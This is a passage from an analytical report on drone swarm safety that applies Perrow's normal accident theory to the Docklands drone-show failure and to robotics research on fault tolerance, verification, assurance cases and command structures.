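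This was a centrally planned fleet, although the report calls it a "swarm." Each drone flew its own list of timed waypoints, as close as about 1.5 m to the next drone. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other, so avoiding collisions depended on each one being in the right place at the right time. Ordinary satellite positioning was too inaccurate, so a ground station sent the drones corrections that reduced the error from several meters to centimeters. One laptop controlled all 500 drones over one Wi-Fi network. They were all the same model, with the same wind limit of 8 m/s (29 km/h).

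Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured a wind of 7 m/s at ground level. The pilot knew that the wind was probably stronger higher up, but did not know that the operator's wind plan included the option of sending up a single drone to check. The pilot also spent 18 of the last 30 minutes working on moving the show, because the 15 m mast of a boat moored beside the launch site was in the way of the planned route. The pilot had not done this before and needed a colleague's help by phone.

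Within about 20 seconds of the launch command, the wind at the drones was 9.9 m/s and 85 of them were showing errors. The control software estimated the wind from the drones' tilt and motor speed and displayed it in a corner of the screen, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew about this display, which a software update had added. It gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. The fleet moved out over the harbor on schedule, and the wind rose from 8.3 to 18.5 m/s in 40 seconds. Drones from the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and collided. At the worst moment, 397 drones reported that they were more than 0.8 m from their planned positions.

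The gust front that defeated the flight plan also defeated the safeguards, which had looked like separate backups in the manual. The pilot commanded the fleet to hold its position, and the drones received the command. But the manufacturer found that the motors, already at full power, could not both hold the drones in place against the wind and keep them in the air, so the drones sank slowly into the harbor. Calling the whole fleet home would probably have caused many collisions, because the drones could not avoid each other, and landing on the spot meant landing in the water.

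The ATSB ruled out interference with satellite navigation because the positions on the laptop's screen matched the camera footage. It also found no sign that anyone had tried to take control of the drones.

In Perrow's terms this was mostly a component failure accident, since any designer would expect wind above the limit to push drones out of position. A few details are closer to a system accident. A boat mast, which had no planned connection to the wind check, took up the pilot's attention. During the critical minute, the crew did not connect the errors with the wind. The pilot said they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the display. But the pilot launched close to a known limit, and Perrow's strict definition excludes accidents in which people disregard warnings.

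### What carries over to decentralized swarms

Drones that follow local rules still share a wind limit, because the rules do not make their motors stronger and identical drones reach their limit all at once. The Budapest quadcopters flew in wind of up to about 40 km/h, well above the limit at Docklands, but a higher limit only raises the wind speed at which all of them get into trouble.

Drones that decide for themselves don't depend on one laptop, one Wi-Fi network and one pilot, as the Docklands fleet did. The first drones to feel the wind could also have warned the others, and neighbors could have moved apart before they collided, neither of which the Docklands fleet could do. It is hard to judge how many drones this would have saved, because the ATSB doesn't list collision losses separately and most of the drones seem to have gone down while trying to hold their position.

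Reacting to neighbors could also have made things worse. At Docklands, a drifting drone damaged only the drones it hit, because no other drone responded to it. In a decentralized swarm, drones that still had some control would have maneuvered to avoid hundreds of drifting ones, using up power they needed against the wind.

The operator's remedies would work for either kind of group. It now sends up single drones to test the wind before a show and has set several points during the launch when the crew can stop it. A military unit could also send up a scout drone, or launch in waves so that one gust doesn't catch the whole swarm. But an enemy would see the scout, and launching in waves gives up some of the mass that is the reason for sending a swarm.

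### Two signs of complexity

Common-mode connections are strong in nearly every swarm, with or without a central planner. Decentralizing a swarm removes the planner and the ground station as shared causes of failure, but the drones still share a model, software, satellites and weather. Mixing several types of drone would weaken these connections, though a swarm bought cheaply in bulk will rarely be mixed. Shared causes also undermine any reliability figure that treats the loss of each drone as an independent event.

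Swarms differ much more in how interconnected their subsystems are. The Docklands fleet shows this sign only weakly, since its drones affected each other only by colliding. A swarm that runs on consensus shows it strongly, because consensus lets every drone change every other drone's estimates. Filters and deliberate divisions between groups can reduce it. Designers face a trade-off between the two signs. Drones that stop sharing position estimates can no longer pass errors to each other, but each then depends entirely on its own satellite receiver, and a single jammer can leave them all without a position fix.

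## What happens when individual drones fail or are lost

Dead batteries, broken motors and gunfire usually remove drones one at a time, unlike a jammed satellite signal, which affects every drone at once. The argument that swarms are loosely coupled is based on these individual losses. If any drone can replace any other, a loss does not spread, and the swarm continues with slightly fewer drones.

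### The case for loose coupling

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, give several reasons to expect a swarm to tolerate the failure of individual members. It has no central part whose failure stops everything, its members are simple and so have less to go wrong, and there are many of them. A swarm has much of this tolerance without the hard work it takes to design it into a conventional distributed system.

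Engineers can put a number on it. A k-out-of-N system has N units and works as long as at least k of them do. If each unit works with probability p, independently of the others, the reliability of the group is

R = Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i working units out of N. Suppose a mission needs 5 drones, a commander sends 10, and each is 90% reliable. All ten work in 35% of missions, exactly nine work in 39%, and so on down to five. These cases add up to 99.985%, or one failure in about 6,800 missions.

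The formula applies only if drones fail independently. If a single cause can also disable all of them with probability s, the reliability becomes (1 − s) × R. With s at 2%, reliability falls to about 98%, or about one failure in 50 missions.

| Drones sent (5 needed) | Chance that each one works | Reliability, independent failures only | Reliability with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.985% | 98.0% |
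| 20 | 90% | Over 99.9999% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 62% | 61% |
| 20 | 50% | 99.4% | 97.4% |

The bottom two rows could describe an attack in which defenders shoot down each drone with a probability of one half. Sending 20 drones instead of 10 then makes success nearly certain rather than a gamble, which is the best argument for using more drones. But adding drones can't raise reliability above 98%, because the shared cause takes out the extra drones too. Winfield and Nembrini's claim that swarms have no common-mode failure point is true of their control but not of the weather they share, as the losses at Docklands showed.

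### Why a partly failed robot does more harm than a dead one

The formula also treats a failed drone as simply gone. Winfield and Nembrini tested this idea on a swarm of wheeled robots that stay together by radio, move toward a beacon and surround it. Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbors, and turns around when it seems to be leaving the group. They listed six faults a robot could have and traced the effect of each on five group behaviors, a method called failure mode and effect analysis.

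Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six were serious. The serious ones all involved a robot that could not drive but whose radio still worked. The other robots counted it as a member and stayed near it, so it anchored the swarm. A robot that lost all power was the least harmful, because the others drove around it. A robot with a broken radio that wandered off alone was classed as a minor effect, but it would be a serious one if the robot were an armed drone.

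Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, then measured the anchoring effect with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots. Under their ω-algorithm, each robot moves away from others that are too close. If it has not had to do so for 2.5 seconds, it turns toward the center of the group, which it estimates from its neighbors' infrared flashes. Robots that can see the beacon keep slightly more distance than those whose view is blocked by other robots. This difference moves the whole group toward the beacon, even though no robot can sense the beacon's direction. The method needs at least five robots.

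The researchers disabled one or two robots and measured the "self-repair time" from the failure until the last robot in the moving group had escaped the failed one.

| Failure among ten robots | Mean self-repair time |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors but working electronics | 879 s |
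| Two robots with dead motors but working electronics | 1,279 s, and only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

A robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about one minute, which is within the chance variation of ten runs. A robot that lost only its motors delayed the swarm by more than nine minutes. It kept flashing, so its neighbors kept turning back toward it, and healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with it. With two such robots, as many as three healthy ones got stuck even in the runs that succeeded.

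A flying drone whose motors stop falls out of the group, so this exact failure cannot happen in the air. But a partly failed drone can still disrupt the group through the parts that work. A drone that makes an emergency landing and keeps transmitting its position could hold back neighbors that follow a cohesion rule, and one that can only fly at half speed could slow a group whose members match velocities. The drone with a broken receiver causes the same kind of failure in the information network by making the others adopt its estimate.

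### Why reliability can fall as the swarm grows

More drones also mean more chances that one of them fails in a harmful way. Winfield and Nembrini give a simple model of this, in which the swarm fails if even one robot loses its motors but stays active, or if all robots die:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here p₁ is the probability that a robot becomes an anchor, and p₆ is the probability that it fails completely. With p₁ at 0.1% and p₆ at 10%, the best swarm size is only three or four robots, and a swarm of 100 is about 90% reliable. The model is too pessimistic, since the simulations suggested that a swarm can sometimes pull free of an anchor. The paper also includes a warning about the result.

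Bjerknes and Winfield built a better model from the self-repair time. In their swarm, speed falls with the square root of the number of robots, while the group's diameter grows with it. A robot can fail anywhere in the group, so on average the group must travel half its diameter, d/2, to leave the robot behind. At speed v this takes

t = d / (2v) = S × N

because the two square roots multiply to N. The constant S comes from the experiment, in which ten robots needed 879 seconds, so S is 87.9 seconds per robot. The model also assumes that the swarm can recover only while at least 90% of its robots work. Each robot fails on average once in eight hours, a figure from a two-year study of 13 other robots.

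The table applies this model to one self-repair period.

| Robots | Self-repair time | Failures expected in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 min | 26 | 10 | Close to 0 |

Doubling the size of a swarm doubles both the number of robots that can fail and the time the swarm takes to recover, so the expected number of failures nearly quadruples, while the number it can tolerate only doubles. At about 35 robots, expected failures begin to exceed tolerable ones, and robots then fail faster than the swarm can leave the failed ones behind. With more reliable robots, a swarm can grow larger before this happens. If each robot failed only once in 24 hours, a swarm of 40 would be 98% reliable.

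These numbers should not be applied to drones. The 90% threshold is extrapolated from ten robots, as Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge, and every failure in the model is of the most harmful kind. Their robots also moved at about 12 cm per minute, while a flock of quadcopters would leave a stranded member behind in seconds. But a drone swarm is still stable only if it can shed or neutralize faulty members faster than new faults appear, and adding members raises the fault rate without necessarily raising the rate at which the swarm can deal with faults. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need an "immune response" to failed or rogue units.

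### Detecting the faulty member

Most work on that immune response has tried to detect robots that behave abnormally. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method in which robots flash lights in step, like fireflies, so that neighbors can identify a robot as faulty when it stops flashing. This finds dead robots but would miss the e-puck with dead motors, which kept flashing. In another method, each robot broadcasts its position and motor commands so that its neighbors can check whether it is where it should be. A third treats whatever most nearby robots do as normal and flags those that behave differently.

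The majority method has an obvious weakness. If a software fault affects most of the swarm, the few healthy drones will look faulty.

O'Keeffe and colleagues tried to identify faults as well as detect them. Each simulated robot keeps a short list of yes-or-no facts about itself, such as whether it has neighbors nearby and whether it is moving fast, and its neighbors estimate the same facts from outside. A robot with a broken motor records that it is driving while its neighbors detect that it is standing still, and this disagreement triggers a diagnosis. The swarm runs a series of tests the first time it meets a fault and stores the pattern. Swarms of 10 to 160 robots diagnosed 68% to 76% of faults from stored patterns.

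The team also repeated the beacon task with one to five faulty robots out of ten. Diagnosis clearly improved the result for most faults. A few faults did not need correcting, because robots that could only see ahead stopped turning back toward the group and led the others to the beacon faster.

The method depends on reliable messages between robots, and the simulations gave each robot only one fault at a time, from a list of six. O'Keeffe and colleagues add that it cannot handle faults that arise from interactions between robots rather than from one robot's hardware or software. A drone that followed its rules correctly would therefore pass every test even if the group went wrong. These interaction faults are the ones that matter most in Perrow's theory.

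Faults that come and go are another gap. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, found no earlier swarm method for handling them. Their example is a satellite signal that fades now and then among obstacles, causing small position errors that spread through the group without triggering an alarm. In their method, robots set up backup communication paths before a fault occurs. Each robot then compares what it receives along the main and backup paths, and switches to the backup while the two disagree. Using this method, formations of 20 robots with moving leaders kept their shape and had few false alarms. But the tests assumed a fault-free leader, and comparing two paths cannot reveal an error that all the robots share.

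Detecting faulty drones can also do harm if the swarm acts on the results too readily. Suppose 2 drones in a swarm of 100 are faulty, and a detector catches 95% of faulty drones but also flags 5% of healthy ones. It will flag about two faulty drones and five healthy ones, so a swarm that expelled every flagged drone would lose more healthy drones than faulty ones. An enemy who could imitate the drones' messages might also trick them into expelling each other.

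### Predicting failures instead of waiting for them

Robots often wear out gradually. As dust builds up on a motor, for example, the motor draws more power before it slows down. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, used this warning period in a simulation of five robots digging a tunnel. Each robot monitored its own power use and drove back for maintenance when that use passed a threshold. This prevented failures inside the tunnel in the cases tested. Without this monitoring, every robot with worn motors eventually stopped permanently.

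O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, replaced the fixed threshold with an antibody-based model that compares each robot's recent behavior with that of the others. In simulations, swarms collecting objects while their hardware wore out kept, on average, between 70% and 97% of the performance they would have had in perfect condition.

*Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) is the most useful test because it compares predicting faults with the usual method of reacting to them. Groups of 5, 10 and 20 simulated robots collected objects in an arena 10 m wide. In the predictive method, a robot with signs of wear returned to base for repair or replacement. In the reactive method, the swarm shut the robot down where it stood, and a new one started from the base. When both methods used the antibody model to find faults, swarms using the predictive method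 collected more objects in ten of eleven comparisons, usually between 64% and 209% more.

Much of that advantage came from the detector, which raised the alarm early. Early alarms help when a robot has to drive home, but they waste robots if the swarm abandons them at the first alarm. When O'Keeffe gave the reactive method a perfect detector with the best possible threshold, the predictive method's results in those ten comparisons ranged from 16% worse to 50% better. The predictive method clearly lost only once, by 60% with the antibody model and 78% against the perfect detector. That test used five robots that had to stay in contact with each other to know their positions, and five were too few for the job anyway.

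The reactive method failed because each robot that shut down became an obstacle. Other robots spent longer driving around it, and some of them wore out there and made the obstacle bigger. In narrow corridors, the dead robots sometimes blocked the way completely. The safeguard created its own feedback loop, even though the base replaced every lost robot.

Flying drones mostly avoid this problem because a drone that shuts down drops out of the airspace, although it may land on someone. Predicting failures also helps them less. A small drone that flies for 30 minutes can have its motors checked between flights, and gunfire gives no early warning. Prediction would help most with drones that stay up for hours or fly many missions.

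### Where gradual decline holds and where it stops

Graceful degradation means that performance declines gradually as units are lost, without a sudden collapse. Amir and Bruckstein (2019), in *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm*, proved it for one task. Robots enter an unknown area one after another and spread out until every location has a robot, while some crash on the way. If c measures how often they crash, from 0 to just below 1, the time to fill an area with n locations is almost certainly no more than about

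8n / (1 − c)

when n is large. At c = 0.5 the limit is twice as high as without crashes, and the time grows smoothly up to very high crash rates. In simulations on a grid of 121 locations, the robots needed 463 time units when none crashed and 715 when 39% of them did.

The proof depends on generous assumptions. Amir and Bruckstein assume that replacements never run out, that a crashed robot never blocks the others, and that robots are safe once they reach their place. Most importantly, they assume that a failed robot vanishes, which was the least harmful kind of failure in the e-puck experiments. They leave robots that misbehave to future research.

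Geometric patterns are another favorable case. Giusti's *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) presents a rule that robots use to arrange themselves into triangular or square lattices, and tests it in simulations and experiments. Since each robot only has to keep the right position relative to its neighbors, the others can close up when one disappears. Giusti writes that such systems are guaranteed to be robust to failures because they are distributed, but the e-puck experiments show that robustness is not guaranteed.

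Performance can also hold steady for a long time and then collapse, because a group may still function after losing many units or stop functioning after losing very few. In the tunnel simulation, the robots found their positions through a chain of contacts leading back to the entrance. Worn sensors made little difference as long as one robot had good sensors, but in every run where all five had worn sensors, the swarm lost its position completely.

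In O'Keeffe's object-collecting simulations, the collapse came much earlier. Two robots out of ten were given bad motors. In an open arena, where every robot knew its own position, the eight healthy robots each collected as much as before. In an arena with corridors, where robots had to stay linked to find their way, the healthy robots' median fell from four objects to zero. The same number of robots were faulty in both arenas, and the difference came from how many others depended on each one.

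Specialization can make a swarm depend on a single drone. If only one drone in a swarm of 20 carries a radar, and the mission needs the radar, the mission can be no more reliable than that drone. If each drone is 90% reliable, the chance of having a working radar is 90%, regardless of the other 19. A second radar drone would raise it to 99%, provided the two fail independently. A commander should therefore count the spares for each role, because the total number of drones can be misleading.

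### Substitutes, alternative methods and buffers

A swarm's extra drones fall between substitutes designed into a system and those that happen to be available, like the colleague in Perrow's university who takes over an absent teacher's class but was not hired as a spare. Planners add the extra drones on purpose, but they don't have to foresee which drone will fail or why, so an extra can replace a lost drone almost as freely as the colleague replaces the teacher. Drones with special equipment or a fixed place in a relay chain can't be replaced as freely.

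Some swarms also have alternative methods. Drones that assign targets by auction can reassign them after a loss, and those with several neighbors can send a message by another route. Similarly, the students in *Accidents, Normal* can take different paths through the same material. A centrally scripted fleet like the one at Docklands lacks these alternatives.

The buffers against partly failed drones are much weaker because they are all designed in. A fault detector covers only the faults its designers thought of, whereas a teacher who sees a colleague behaving strangely can respond to a problem no one imagined. Each buffer also adds connections, as Hagen found with backup components, because backup paths and the power to expel a neighbor give drones new ways to affect each other.

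A swarm of identical drones with spare members is loosely coupled when drones crash or an enemy shoots them down, provided the losses are independent. When a drone fails but stays in the group, coupling depends on whether the others can recognize the fault and ignore the drone before reacting to it.

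## Finding unplanned interactions before a swarm is used

A fault detector catches only the faults its designers thought of, so its value depends on how much they can learn about a swarm before anyone relies on it. Perrow treats limited understanding of a system as a sign of interactive complexity. If engineers could work out in advance every way the drones affect each other, the swarm would sit near the linear end of the complexity axis, however intricate it looked. Engineers usually study these interactions by flying the swarm or simulating it. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, consider this insufficient for autonomous robots. Tests cover only the runs that took place, and a system accident may need a combination of events that never occurred in them.

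### Proofs about small models

Model checking replaces trial runs with an exhaustive search. Engineers describe the robots and their surroundings in a simplified model and state a property it should have, such as "no robot ever loses the group for good." A program then goes through every state the model can reach and looks for a violation.

The number of possible states grows very quickly as robots are added. A robot that stands on one of 25 squares, faces one of four directions and is in one of two modes has 200 possible states. Two such robots have 40,000 combined states, and ten have about 10²³. Researchers call this state explosion. According to *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015), earlier checks could handle at most three robots on an eight-by-eight grid, so researchers had to extrapolate to larger swarms.

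Extrapolating from small swarms is risky because a property that holds for one can fail when a single robot is added. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, examined the alpha algorithm, a method for keeping robots together by radio contact. A robot drives forward while it has enough neighbors in range. When it loses contact, it turns around and drives back, and when it regains contact, it makes a random quarter turn and goes forward again. On a board of 25 squares whose edges wrap around, two robots that lose contact always regain it, because both turn around and meet. With three robots, contact can be lost permanently. If two drive east and one drives west, the pair stay in contact and keep going, while the third turns around and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up.

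Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that the property also fails for every larger swarm. To prove this, they found a cutoff of three robots, the size beyond which adding more no longer changes whether such properties hold. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes of computing and checking three robots took 15 seconds, while a direct check of seven robots ran out of time. In their earlier paper, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), a check of two robots settled a property for any number of robots in under 0.1 seconds, while the program could not build the model for 90 robots within an hour.

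But some swarms have no cutoff, so a search for one may never end. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it for every possible swarm. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano found that the problem is also undecidable when robots act partly by chance, although their partial method settles some examples.

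In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio asked the narrower question of whether a property holds from some swarm size upward, which they can always answer for one property at a time. They applied their method to the beta algorithm, in which robots react when a neighbor drops out of range, and concluded that no swarm of 16 or more robots on their 25-square board is guaranteed to settle into one lasting cluster. They also warn that a rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation might fail when an eleventh joins, much as the phase diagram for circling robots predicts a break-up at 31.

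These models can cover any number of robots because they are so simplified. The robots are identical and move in step on a tiny board, and the model of the alpha algorithm has no collision avoidance. Models closer to real controllers handle far fewer robots. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which checking such models was feasible only for fewer than four robots. A failure found in either kind of model is a warning, because real robots that follow the same rules may well fail in the same way. A proof of success is weaker evidence about real drones, because wind, braking distance and late messages cause many of their interactions, and a model may leave these out.

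### Proofs that last four seconds

Drones can also check for possible collisions in flight. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes a test of this in 140 outdoor flights, six of them by a swarm of eight quadcopters. Each drone repeatedly calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for error in its satellite position. A drone flying east at 10 m/s that knows its position to within 2 m has a box that stretches from about 2 m behind it to 42 m ahead. Each drone broadcasts its box and takes avoiding action if another drone's box overlaps its own.

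The swarm avoided all collisions. The boxes are deliberately too large, so some alarms are false. A drone with more computing time can draw a tighter box. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after one millisecond of calculation but not after 50 milliseconds.

A full check took about half a second, most of it spent on the radio broadcast. With that delay, fast drones that meet head-on still need a wide gap, so the check doesn't make very dense flight safe. It also covers only collisions, so a swarm could pass every check while all its drones agreed on a false position for a truck.

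Phillips and colleagues also found that researchers rarely test swarms in realistic conditions. Of 330 recent papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms, 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% included one with more than three drones.

### A safety case for a robot cloakroom

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build one for a swarm, because existing robot standards cover individual robots and not the behavior of the group. They adapted a process for building assurance cases for machine learning components. Their example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

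| Stage | What the engineers do | In the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Describe the swarm, its surroundings, its intended behavior and the hazards | Robots might block an important route |
| Safety requirements | Turn the hazards into limits for the swarm | Fewer than one collision a day above 0.5 m/s when nothing is faulty |
| Data | Decide which conditions the tests must cover | Repeat simulations for each kind of fault and in each environment |
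| Behavior | Write rules for the single robot and test the group | Limit the robots' speed, or add cameras to detect obstacles |
| Verification | Check each requirement with a suitable method | Trials for broken motors, formal analysis for how long robots stand still |
| Deployment | Test in the real setting and log expected differences from earlier tests | Begin in a controlled storage area |

The team repeats earlier stages when later ones reveal a problem. The second stage is the most useful for finding unplanned interactions, because the team can set a limit on the whole group without predicting what might go wrong. One requirement is that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery site at any time. Checking this would reveal healthy robots stuck around a faulty one, as in the e-puck experiments.

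Some of the limits would be very hard to confirm. One allows hard collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when 10% of the robots lose all communication. If the swarm normally has at most one hard collision a day, that is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days. Only simulation could produce that much evidence, so the argument would depend on the simulation's accuracy. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked almost all their example requirements in a simulated copy of a 4 m by 4 m laboratory, which is a poor guide to an event with thousands of guests. They acknowledge that a gap between tests and everyday use will remain, and leave a full worked example of the process to future research.

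### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by listing each part's possible faults, as Winfield and Nembrini did for their robots, or with fault trees, which trace an accident back to the events that could have caused it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for instructions that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if every part works. An extension, STPA-Coordination, also examines how several controllers, human or automatic, work together.

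Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied it to Valkyrie, a Norwegian Defence Research Establishment swarm system with three types of drone. They observed a five-day certification course in which trainees flew up to three drones at once. A mission operator assigned tasks, and a vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The two regularly swapped roles.

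The analysts first defined the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then drew a diagram of who controls whom and looked for unsafe instructions under nine headings, such as authority, communication and predictability. For each unsafe instruction, they worked out how it could lead to a loss and what would prevent it.

They found that operators sometimes mistook a command for a remark between equals, or the reverse, particularly when swapping roles, which delayed tasks. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" came so often that operators missed some or reacted late. Operators were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue its task. The drones' fallback procedures for lost links and low batteries, however, worked reliably. The hazards often involved several of the nine headings. Stensrud and colleagues proposed clearer displays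 of task status and authority, filters for alerts and more training with changing scenarios.

A list of broken parts would include none of these problems, because nothing had broken. Stensrud and colleagues argue that fault trees are inadequate here, but they did not draw one for comparison, and a fault tree can include human errors if someone thinks of them. They also used the method to organize difficulties people had already observed, which is weaker evidence for it than predicting them would have been. All the problems they describe arose between people, or between people and drones, so the study provides little evidence about how a hundred drones would affect each other.

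### Whether Perrow gives up too early

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also dispute the theory behind the chart. They agree with Perrow that complexity and coupling raise risk, but reject his conclusion that accidents in such systems are unavoidable. As they read him, Perrow believes that every safety measure adds complexity because he considers only redundancy, meaning backup parts and procedures. Engineers can also remove a hazard, separate parts or block a dangerous action with an interlock. Engineers don't need to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats, for example, help whatever caused the ship to sink.

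They also object to Perrow's focus on failures, because parts that work as intended can interact dangerously. This objection is particularly strong for swarms. In the alpha algorithm, all three robots obey their rules and the group still breaks up. Perrow's strict definition requires several failures, so an accident resulting from the breakup would not be a system accident, even though nobody planned the interaction and the operators might not understand it.

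Their argument also shows how loose his categories are. They point out that tight coupling itself produces complexity, so the two axes are not independent. Researchers also disagree about where familiar systems belong. Those who study "high reliability organizations", which run hazardous operations with few accidents, cite air traffic control and aircraft carriers as proof that complex, tightly coupled systems can be safe. Dulac and colleagues reply that both are fairly simple and loosely coupled, since controllers keep aircraft well apart and carriers can usually delay or divert a landing. Their reply supports Perrow's theory, but the theory is hard to refute when critics and defenders can put the same system in different cells. A swarm's place on the chart is open to the same dispute unless researchers first agree on how to measure the signs of complexity and coupling.

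### Accidents that begin in a contract

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that military software accidents often originate in how armed forces buy and develop software, a much earlier stage than the one where Perrow looks for causes. In the usual "waterfall" process, a contractor works in sequence from requirements to design, code and tests. Users try the system near the end, when changing the design is expensive.

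Late in the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a correction but did not prioritize it, because they thought crews were unlikely to run the system for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause and had a remedy. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen controls let crew members at different stations take over the steering, which caused confusion. The people who modernized the controls had not consulted the Navy's own experts on designing equipment for users.

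Ding's positive example is the software that scheduled flights for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When it became overloaded, an Air Force team that worked closely with its users fixed it within 12 hours. He cautions that this was only one mission.

Ding's explanation complements Perrow's more than it replaces it. He concedes that the false missile tracks behind the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 fit Perrow's theory fairly well, and that the way militaries buy software can lead them to end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. The reported trouble between suppliers' products in the Navy's boat tests and the overlooked wind display at Docklands both support Ding's explanation.

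His remedy, frequent updates with user feedback, creates a problem for swarms. An update can fix a known fault, but it also changes how every drone reacts to its neighbors, so earlier proofs and test flights may no longer apply. If only half the drones are updated before a mission, the commander has two kinds of drone in the air and no evidence about how they behave together.

### Safeguards that add interactions

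In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson's group quotes this example, but it is also Perrow's best reply to them. The safeguards that researchers propose for swarms could cause accidents in a similar way.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a safety monitor on separate hardware that overrides unpredictable swarm software when the software breaks a fixed limit. By its calculation, the swarm could stay below one hazardous failure in ten million hours only if the monitor's coverage exceeded 0.9991. If coverage means the share of dangerous faults the monitor catches, it must miss fewer than one in about 1,100. That makes the monitor itself a critical part. Separate hardware limits what the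 monitor can disturb inside a drone, but when it takes over, the drone may behave in a way that nearby drones did not predict, and they have to react.

The collision check that Phillips and colleagues tested depends on the radio network. Each round requires eight broadcasts with eight drones and would require 80 with 80, and jamming could prevent the check just when the drones are dodging gunfire. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) addresses lost messages with a monitor that can report "unknown" where a simpler one would indicate no problem. This is more accurate, but an operator then has to decide how to respond while the swarm keeps flying.

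Perrow's reply is much weaker against measures that reduce something, such as the swarm's density or the number of messages its drones exchange. Leveson's group is right that engineers have these options. But these measures make a swarm less useful, so a commander in wartime may well choose to add a monitor and keep the dense formation.

### How limited the understanding is

All these methods largely leave out four things: opponents, scale, mixed fleets and software updates. An opponent will look for situations that the designers did not model, and no test can include everything a future enemy might try. Outdoor tests with more than a few drones are rare, and a swarm's properties can change when a single robot is added. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) found that the swarm verification methods it reviewed covered only robots that all behave alike, and that it was unclear how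 to link proofs about single robots to proofs about the group. Software updates can quickly make existing evidence out of date.

Engineers therefore have a limited understanding of drone swarms, which Perrow counts as a sign of interactive complexity, but the reason differs from that in a chemical plant. They know each drone's rules exactly because they wrote them, but they don't know all the combinations those rules can produce. This gap is easier to reduce, because an army could crash a hundred cheap drones in an afternoon and learn from each crash, while nobody can melt down a series of reactors as a test. So far, though, few researchers have tested swarms outdoors.

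The sign is weak for a small group of identical drones carrying out one operator's plan, such as the five in Maryland, but strong for a large decentralized swarm in combat. Its designers may never have tested it at that size, with that mix of drones or against that enemy.

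## Who should decide: central command or the drones

Testing will never reveal every way in which drones can affect each other, so someone has to deal with surprises during the mission. Perrow argued that no organization can do this well if its system is both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties require opposite kinds of authority.

In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before people can discuss it, so someone who sees the whole system has to choose a response, and everyone else has to carry it out immediately and in the right order. In a complex system, the center often doesn't know what has gone wrong, so the people closest to the trouble have to investigate, try things and sometimes depart from the procedure. Central control can work for a dam, which is tightly coupled but linear, and departments can make their own decisions at a university, which is complex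 but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so the same operators have to obey at once and also improvise. At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident worse by following their training.

### The dilemma in each control model

Tight coupling calls for a central planner, which can redirect every drone at once and keep two of them from attacking the same truck. But the planner has only the information the drones report, in categories its designers chose. The fleet at Docklands had central control, and its crew did not connect the drones' errors with the wind.

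Hierarchical control moves some decisions closer to where something unexpected happens. A human squad controller may make sense of something odd in the northern half of the road. A problem that involves both halves is harder, because neither controller sees all of it.

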